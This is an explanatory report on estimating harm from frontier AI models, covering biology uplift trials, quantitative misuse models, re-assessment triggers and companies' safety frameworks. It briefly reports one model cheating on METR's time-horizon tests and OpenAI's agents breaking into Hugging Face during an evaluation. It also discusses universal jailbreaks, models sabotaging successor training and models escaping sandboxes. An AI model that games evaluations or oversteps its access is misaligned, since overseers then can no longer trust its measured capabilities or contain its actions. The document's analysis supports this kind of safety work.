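Evaluators will seldom know any of the three factors well. Suppose they are 90% confident that each one lies within a factor of 10 of their best guess, in either direction. Suppose also that each is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so a guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. On a scale of powers of ten, each factor is then uncertain by 1. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

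√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73, and 10^1.73 ≈ 54.

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction, so the $10 million estimate becomes a range from about $185,000 to $540 million.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. An expert who overestimates the number of attackers may also overestimate their skill and the damage they do, and if all three errors always moved together, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Splitting the problem into more factors does not help unless evaluators can estimate the smaller pieces more accurately. Even with independent errors, six factors that are each uncertain by a factor of 10 give a product uncertain by a factor of about 280.

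Experiments can narrow a factor, but even perfect knowledge of one of the three would only reduce the overall uncertainty from 54 to 26.

### Trials with novices

How much a model raises someone's probability of success is the factor a developer can test most directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

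From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

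The preregistered primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

The study could also have missed a real effect, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

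Participants with access to models made more partial progress than those without. Among them, 68.8% completed the cell-culture task, against 55.3% of the others, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a post-hoc analysis, one not in the original plan. They estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the interval also includes no benefit and a small disadvantage.

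Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with one's hands. The models often gave wrong answers on tasks that required analysing genetic sequences. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

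The two studies measured different things, so a threat model can include both results. A model may remove most of the difficulty of planning but leave laboratory work nearly as hard as before. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice, is one reason AI's effect on biological capability is so hard to quantify.

The laboratory trial is now a poor guide to current systems. Its participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The measured success rates are therefore too high for a complete project, but stronger models and more practised users would raise them. The researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of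 "worst-case frontier risk".

Experts overestimated both the baseline success rate and the effect of AI models. In a companion survey, biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected success rates of 12% without the models and 27% with them. This is a reason for caution about the quantitative models below, which depend heavily on expert judgement.

### Quantitative models of misuse

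Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how a capability result would change the risk from a single person or very small group trying to start an epidemic. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, considers two capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if a trial shows that it raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and the second if it helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

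Righetti's model has six factors. The first is the number of people at each of three levels of training. The next three are the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who could overcome the other obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. The table gives the central estimates with their 90% ranges.

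| | Before either threshold | After both, with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and avoid being stopped | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,000–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than specialists are.

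Righetti's results also show how factors interact. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the AI model only raises science graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises, to one person per million. If both happen, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer that tests laboratory skill and assumes motivation stays constant could therefore miss much of the risk.

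Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their ranges spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. Some reviewers' ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft containing the original figures and reasoning, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

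The trial offers a rough check on whether the mid-2025 models had crossed the laboratory threshold. A 95% interval for the difference in success rates, calculated from the trial's counts, runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. A gain of 10 points therefore looks unlikely for those models, although the trial's tasks were not identical to the test Righetti describes. The trial cannot show whether the models of late 2026 have crossed the threshold.

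Murray and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. For each kind of attack, they first used past cases and reports about criminal groups to estimate the annual damage with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

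Nine security experts gave estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence in that range. To cover all nine attacks, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's estimates, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution.

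According to these estimates, the best models of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The risk appeared to fall in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the most damaging outcomes and lowered the average.

Human and simulated experts nearly agreed on probabilities. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and the human estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. One person gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. The benchmarks were also imperfect, since neither tests the ability to deceive people, which many attacks require.

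Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree, and so which factor most needs better data. A developer could also use them to compare two safeguards, because an error in the number of attackers affects both estimates equally.

### What else determines the reach

Two models with the same capability can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how many people use them. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in one task out of 100,000. If the public gives it 10 million tasks a day, it will overstep 100 times a day.

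Releasing a model with open weights increases the number of possible attackers and takes away the developer's means of stopping them. With a hosted model, the developer can ban an account or fix a jailbreak. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines, remove its refusals (as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss), and pass copies to others. Stolen weights carry the same danger, though thieves may have reasons not to share them.

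Attack tools also spread by copying. Once a skilled person has used a model to write working malware, thousands of unskilled people can run it without going through the difficult stages themselves. The formula still works, but evaluators can no longer treat the attempts as independent.

Independence matters just as much for failures. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a serious failure in its AI system. If the failures are independent, about one hospital fails in an average year, and the others can take its patients. If all 1,000 use the same model and share the same flaw, they may all fail together about once in 1,000 years. Both cases average one failure per year, but the shared flaw can cause a disaster that independent failures almost never would.

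Clymer and colleagues simulate a similar event, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards for any request, improving every attacker's chances at once. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because attackers need a long time to make use of the help. A developer that could respond within a month would be in time, but the same response would be too slow for an attack that takes three days.

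Some harm is also irreversible. A company with good backups can restore its files, but nobody can undo an epidemic that has spread to several countries. People normally correct a bad risk estimate through experience, but when the harm is irreversible, they may correct it only after most of the damage has happened.

Stronger defences can make an attack less likely to succeed and less harmful if it does. Defenders who use AI to find and repair software flaws make break-ins less likely to work, and vaccines reduce the number of deaths from an epidemic. Defences vary between places and change over time, so the risk from a model can rise after release even if the model stays the same. The risk can also rise if a skilled criminal group starts using the model.

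### Typical harm and worst-case harm

In the three-factor ransomware example, the estimated annual harm has a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $540 million. A few very large values pull the average up to around $190 million, about 19 times the median, so a developer that reports only the median leaves out most of the expected harm.

Righetti found the same pattern in data on natural epidemics. Most of the sources implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per large epidemic. Without the rare events that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

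The inputs can also be typical or extreme. The laboratory trial measured the average effect on ordinary novices, but only one person needs to succeed for a terrorist attack to occur, and that person may be unusually able and persistent. To estimate the worst case, evaluators would use the strongest available elicitation and assume a skilled attacker.

Taking the worst plausible value for every factor would be a mistake, though. In the ransomware example, combining the top values of all three ranges gives $10 billion a year, a thousand times the median, but the chance that all three factors are that high is only 1 in 8,000. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious can "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Evaluators can avoid the problem by combining the full ranges and then taking a high percentile of the result.

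### When the error bars are too wide

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends that developers estimate harm numerically wherever the risk allows it. If the error bars are unacceptably large, developers should instead write a set of representative harmful scenarios and judge how far events have moved towards each one. If they cannot do that either, they should sort models by capability alone.

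Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is the area best suited to numerical estimates, because organisations already report many attacks, which provides a baseline, and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Loss of control, in which a model acts against the intentions of its designers or users, is much harder to quantify because the possible outcomes vary so widely. They add that developers are badly placed to estimate some inputs, such as what malicious groups can do, and that governments may have to supply those estimates.

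They do not specify how wide a range is too wide. A sensible test is whether the range crosses a boundary between two decisions. In their example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic after both thresholds, 0.15% to 12.75%, includes both figures, so it could not show whether the model's risk was acceptable. If society would accept no more than 0.01%, the same range would be precise enough, because all of it lies above that limit.

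Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety margin that grows with the measurement error and the severity of the harm. But if an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 54, covering the whole error means treating a model as dangerous once its estimated harm reaches 1/54 of the unacceptable level. Many harmless models would probably exceed that threshold.

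## Re-measuring the hazard as training continues

Every harm estimate starts from a capability score, which applies to one version of a model with the tools it had when tested. After the test, developers continue training the model, and users find better ways to use released versions. Someone therefore has to decide when to repeat the assessment and estimate how much the model could improve before then.

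### How a model outgrows its assessment

Suppose a company tests a checkpoint in March and finds that it cannot break into a well-defended network. Further pre-training then teaches the model more about how networks operate, reinforcement learning teaches it to keep going when its first approach fails, and fine-tuning on security code adds specialist skill. By June, the March result is a poor guide to what the model can do.

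The size of the gain is hard to predict because the same kind of training can help in one field and not in another. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity.

A model can also become more capable while its weights stay the same. An outside programmer might write a scaffold that lets it keep notes during a long attack, or connect it to a better browser. Users can use more computing power on each task, for example by allowing several attempts, which raised Google DeepMind's score for AI research skill.

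Improvements like these often come after release, so a hazard measurement that was accurate at release can be too low a year later. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, therefore requires a full assessment before the first deployment and another every six months. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights, so it can use a repeat assessment only to warn others.

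### What triggers a new assessment

Thorough tests take too long to run on every checkpoint, so developers write rules for when to run them. Many of these rules have used effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into training with the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tripling both the computing power and the efficiency of the methods increases effective compute ninefold.

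Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also set a three-month interval between tests. According to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), one round finished three days late because the teams were still improving their elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic moved to a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, explaining that the three-month deadline had led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. A blogger who quoted this explanation in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought six months acceptable for the models of the time. For models closer to being dangerous, the blogger preferred testing the final model before release, but admitted that this would delay releases and tempt companies to rush.

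One weakness of the fourfold rule was that it did not count post-training toward effective compute and relied on a six-month time limit to cover it. A company could spend heavily on reinforcement learning and greatly improve a model within those six months without increasing effective compute as the rule counted it.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the main provisions of version 3.4 contain no compute multiple. The table compares Anthropic's old and new rules with METR's template and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

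| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A risk report every 3–6 months, plus a separate analysis when a release is significantly more capable or an internal model poses significantly more risk | In effect since July 2026 |
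| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The first external release of a new frontier model, then any later version with a large enough gain | Current since April 2026 |
| METR's template | A benchmark score above a set level, fourfold effective compute, or six months | An example for companies to adapt |

The current company rules depend much more on judgement than the fourfold rule did. Anthropic must publish its analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier. It can't determine that without measuring something, but the rule sets no date for the measurement.

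In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promised to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". Under the 2026 version, after a post-training run, the company compares checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment, using general benchmarks and features such as size. This is a good baseline because it captures cumulative gains. If five updates each raised a score by 10%, the total gain would be 61%, which a developer that compared each version only with the one before might never notice. However, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment only if it also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. That belief is much harder to audit than a compute multiple, which was a crude trigger but one that an auditor could have checked with access to the training records.

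### Forecasting from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A developer that could predict a model's capabilities would need fewer tests. The usual method is to train several small models with increasing amounts of compute, fit a curve (called a scaling law) to their scores, and extend it to the size of the planned model. In METR's template, a developer would use scaling laws and test results to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. A third party would have to approve the safety case before the developer could scale up its leading model.

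Forecasts of this kind work best for broad measures that improve gradually, such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can measure perplexity on scientific writing during training, before the usual benchmarks become informative. An early checkpoint may fail a benchmark only because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. However, a model that predicts biology papers well may still be unable to explain why an experiment failed. The Forum acknowledges that extrapolating from early checkpoints is hard, and that nobody can yet reliably predict how particular benchmark gains will affect real-world capabilities.

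Long tasks show why capabilities can seem to arrive suddenly. In an attack with 32 steps, for example, a model might have the same chance of success at each step, with a single failure ending the attempt.

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

An evaluator who measured only complete attacks would see almost no successes as the success rate at each step rose from 80% to 90%, and might expect the next model to fail too. If that model succeeded at each step 98% of the time, it would complete more than half its attempts. Scores for the individual steps would have given a much earlier warning. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a good model can recover from some mistakes, so the rise may be less steep than in the table.

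New kinds of ability are even harder to forecast. If developers fit a curve to models without computer use, they can't use it to predict what computer use will add. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering new kinds of ability separately, even in a model that scores lower than its predecessors on traditional benchmarks.

Anthropic ran into these limits with its first policy, which called for evaluators to show that a model would stay below the dangerous level even with six times the effective compute. Anthropic later reported that, in one field, its tests were not designed to show this and its methods could not produce confident predictions anyway. It used past observations and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

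### How large a safety margin has to be

If developers can't forecast a model's capabilities precisely, they can leave room for error. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that are meant to warn it when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert and the dangerous level therefore has to be at least as large as the growth between two assessments:

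growth = 2^(time between assessments ÷ doubling time)

If a capability doubles every four months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between assessments six months apart. With a doubling time of 89 days, the factor is about 4.1.

Both doubling times come from trends in METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the 89-day doubling time among models released since 2024, compared with about seven months for the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, later estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version, in which the model must succeed 80% of the time. These trends are based mostly on software tasks. They do not show that skill in biology grows at the same rate, or that a model with twice the time horizon can do twice the harm.

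The newest time-horizon measurements are the least certain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the leading models have reached that range. METR also has no robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. These measurements are therefore too uncertain to show whether the trend sped up or slowed down during 2026.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. A developer that assesses the model every six months should set its alert at about 14 hours if the doubling time is four months, and just below 10 hours if it is 89 days. If the dangerous level were 80 hours, the alert would be at 28 hours even with the slower doubling time, and METR's current tasks cannot measure that level reliably.

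These margins assume that the developer can get results and act on them immediately. If assessments start six months apart, testing takes a month, and building stronger safeguards takes two more, nine months may pass between the start of one assessment and protection based on the next. In that time, the model's capability could grow by a factor of 4.8 with a four-month doubling time, or 8.4 with an 89-day one. A developer can shorten the delay by building safeguards before it needs them.

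The margin also has to cover measurement error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the upper end of the interval around METR's estimate was about 2.2 times the estimate itself. A cautious developer would multiply the 2.8-fold growth between assessments by 2.2, for a margin of about 6 times.

Weak elicitation can also use up some of the margin. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, but said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, however, wrote in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. There was less room for such mistakes by February 2026,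 when Anthropic wrote that its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

A margin based on past growth can also fail if progress speeds up. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, growth over six months would rise from 2.8 times to 8 times. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes its buffer inadequate. Testing more often is simpler, but Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that it may make the tests worse. It seems better to run quick automated tests on many checkpoints and thorough tests at longer intervals.

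### Two measured changes in cyber capability

OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag challenges show how much can change between assessments. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. A company that tested GPT-5 in August and planned its next assessment for February would have missed the whole increase.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is specialised for long programming jobs, so part of the gain may come from specialisation rather than a general advance. This affects how far one can extrapolate the trend, but it is no reason for the developer to delay testing, since attackers can use a specialised model as easily as a general one. The score can also rise by at most 24 more points, so later progress would look slower on this test even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

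In the second case, the UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. A complete attack took 32 steps. The earlier checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10.

The success rate seems to have doubled, but 20 runs are too few to establish that. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split the 9 successes 4 and 5 about 63% of the time, and at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 the other 37%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, therefore gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

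The results also do not show that the checkpoints were equally good. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under the simplified model in the table above, a rise in the success rate at each step from about 96% to 98% would be enough to produce that difference.

The comparison between checkpoints hardly matters for deciding whether the model can complete the attack at all, because the first checkpoint had already done so three times. It matters more for estimating harm, because ten runs per checkpoint leave the attacker's chance of success very uncertain.

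### When the final model differs from the tested one

Evaluators can rarely wait for the final model. If testing takes two weeks and the company wants to release the model as soon as training ends, they have to start with an earlier checkpoint. Meanwhile, the developers may fix a fault in how the model uses tools, teach it to refuse more requests, or add another round of reinforcement learning. The final model may be more capable than the tested one, or it may look weaker only because it refuses more requests.

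A company can avoid the problem by freezing the model until the tests are complete, though this causes a delay. Otherwise it can test an earlier checkpoint thoroughly and then look for changes in the final one. Google DeepMind's framework allows "light-weight" versions of its dangerous-capability tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that a later version is still below a threshold. These tests can catch a general improvement, but they may miss a change in the one skill an attacker lacks. It would therefore be sensible to repeat the tests of known bottlenecks even when the general scores have barely changed.

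Outside evaluators also need to know which version of a model they have tested. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short string computed from the exact weights, so the auditor could later confirm that the company was using the checkpoint it had registered. But even a trivial change to the weights would produce a different hash. Unless every change restarts the tests, someone has to decide how similar two checkpoints must be for one's test results to apply to the other, and annawang leaves that choice open.

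### Testing before internal use

An assessment just before release can come too late, because the company's own staff may have already used the model for months. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between risks that need wide access and risks that do not. A novice who wants help with a weapon usually has to wait for the release. But even before release, a model that takes unexpected actions by itself can do harm inside the company, and a spy can steal the weights during training.

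In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor, and adds that many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures as on the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) supports this last point, acknowledging that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use that involved tools.

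Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it wants to place its staff inside AI companies as evaluators. Its argument about timing is still correct, because a test run after an incident cannot prevent that incident.

OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Internal use gives the model much wider access. Employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy. OpenAI has also begun to test for dangerous capabilities well before release. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

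Outside evaluators are getting earlier access too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal resources that can include checkpoints and training data. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

The other companies' rules are less strict about internal use. Google DeepMind requires its full capability assessment before the first external release. For models that reach its threshold for automating AI research, it also requires an acceptable residual risk before "high-risk" internal deployment. For misuse, it applies the corresponding requirement only to external deployment. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers models already in internal use, so staff may work with a model for weeks before the company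 publishes its analysis. METR's template is stricter for a model that could automate AI research, and calls for a safety case before any internal deployment.

annawang's proposal would go further by setting a minimum waiting period in law. Staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after its registration, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The rule would cover models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and an auditor could make exceptions in emergencies. Training could continue during the wait. annawang chose this because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints, and because better training methods would accumulate during the pause.

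The faster models improve, the more a developer would give up by waiting. If time horizons double every 89 days, a 90-day wait would leave staff working with models whose time horizons are about half those of the newest checkpoints. That is a large sacrifice for a company whose competitors do not have to wait, which may be why annawang proposes a law rather than a voluntary promise. A fixed wait would guarantee time for testing, but evaluators could still spend it on weak tests. The developer would also still need a measurement to decide whether a new model was capable enough for the rule to apply.

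## Turning the findings into a choice of safeguards

Developers usually connect measurements to decisions through if-then rules, also called if-then commitments, which require specific safeguards if a model has a specific capability. A complete rule also sets a deadline for having the safeguards in place. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, its developer might have to add a biology filter before anyone outside the company uses it.

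People can agree on a rule like this while disagreeing about how soon a model will reach X, and the rule places little burden on a developer while its models are weak. But once a model reaches X, the company has a nearly finished product and a release date, so its managers have a strong incentive to interpret a vague rule leniently.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that early company policies shared, including plans to halt development if a worrying capability emerged before suitable safeguards were ready. Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral promise to halt, and OpenAI has announced a revision of its framework.

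### One finding in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example to follow because it separates the steps clearly. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, by which OpenAI means events that kill or badly injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Suppose a new model completes 78% of a set of simulated network attacks, and OpenAI decided beforehand that 70% would suggest the model had reached its High threshold for cybersecurity (both numbers are invented). The testers put the score in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might affect how to interpret it, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The score alone doesn't decide the outcome, because the group also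 considers how good the tests were. It can conclude that the model has reached High or that it has not, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming.

If the group decides on High, staff list the plausible ways this release could lead to severe harm. A criminal could request a working attack through the public product, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could attack a system that nobody told it to attack. For each, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well they work, and how effective they must be. They compile the results in a Safeguards Report, which must also assess the residual risk and state the limitations of the evidence.

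OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers the measured capability, the threat model, the evidence on the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. If red-teamers got past the filter in an afternoon, the group could ask for a stronger filter or recommend releasing the model only to a few vetted organisations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation, while a board committee oversees the process.

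### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented ones. The table simplifies the thresholds.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
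| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

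At the High capability level, the required safeguards depend on the field. OpenAI requires security controls during development in all three. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can break into other people's systems might also get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. For self-improvement, it lists only the security controls.

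At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards earlier, during development, even if it never plans to release the model. But the 2025 text did not specify those safeguards. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI announced its revision on 18 August 2026, 11 days after it determined that its model Astra might have reached that level. It later designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

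OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The exception is reasonable for one release, since attackers could use the other model. But it has the same weakness as comparing each open-weight model with the last one, because several companies could each make a small, defensible adjustment and together leave protection much weaker.

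### How other rules order the steps

Google DeepMind distinguishes the inherent risk a model poses before safeguards from the residual risk that remains with them in place. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, when a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve.

In the first version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta started by listing catastrophic outcomes. It then described threat scenarios that could lead to them and judged how much a model would help someone carry out each scenario. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario, Meta would stop development. If it gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta would not release it and would restrict access within the company. The word "uniquely" makes the stricter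 rule hard to trigger. In the invented ransomware example, the model made a gang's success five times as likely, but the gang could sometimes succeed without it. Under Meta's rules, a comparable finding for a catastrophic attack would probably block a release but not stop development.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be a conventional set of if-then rules, with a promise to pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, Anthropic uses regular risk reports to argue that the overall risk is acceptable.

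Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument is built. Its section on misalignment starts with the hazard, claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low. It then claims that the safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed. The argument can cover dangers that nobody wrote a threshold for. But an outsider can hardly check whether "somewhat likely" is right, whereas it is fairly easy to check whether a company kept a promise to pause.

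The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Developers that sign the Code identify and analyse a model's systemic risks, then decide whether those risks are acceptable under criteria they set themselves in advance. They should go ahead with developing or selling the model only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and assess it again. This sequence is close to the ISO order.

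The Code can change which hazards a company examines. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. But the Code names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, so the separate document that OpenAI wrote in 2026 to meet the Code and California's law includes it. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not yet list manipulation among the areas in which the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence and loss of control.

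### Thirty days for the US government

Government testing of AI models before release is voluntary in the United States. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished its testing framework by early August but had not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

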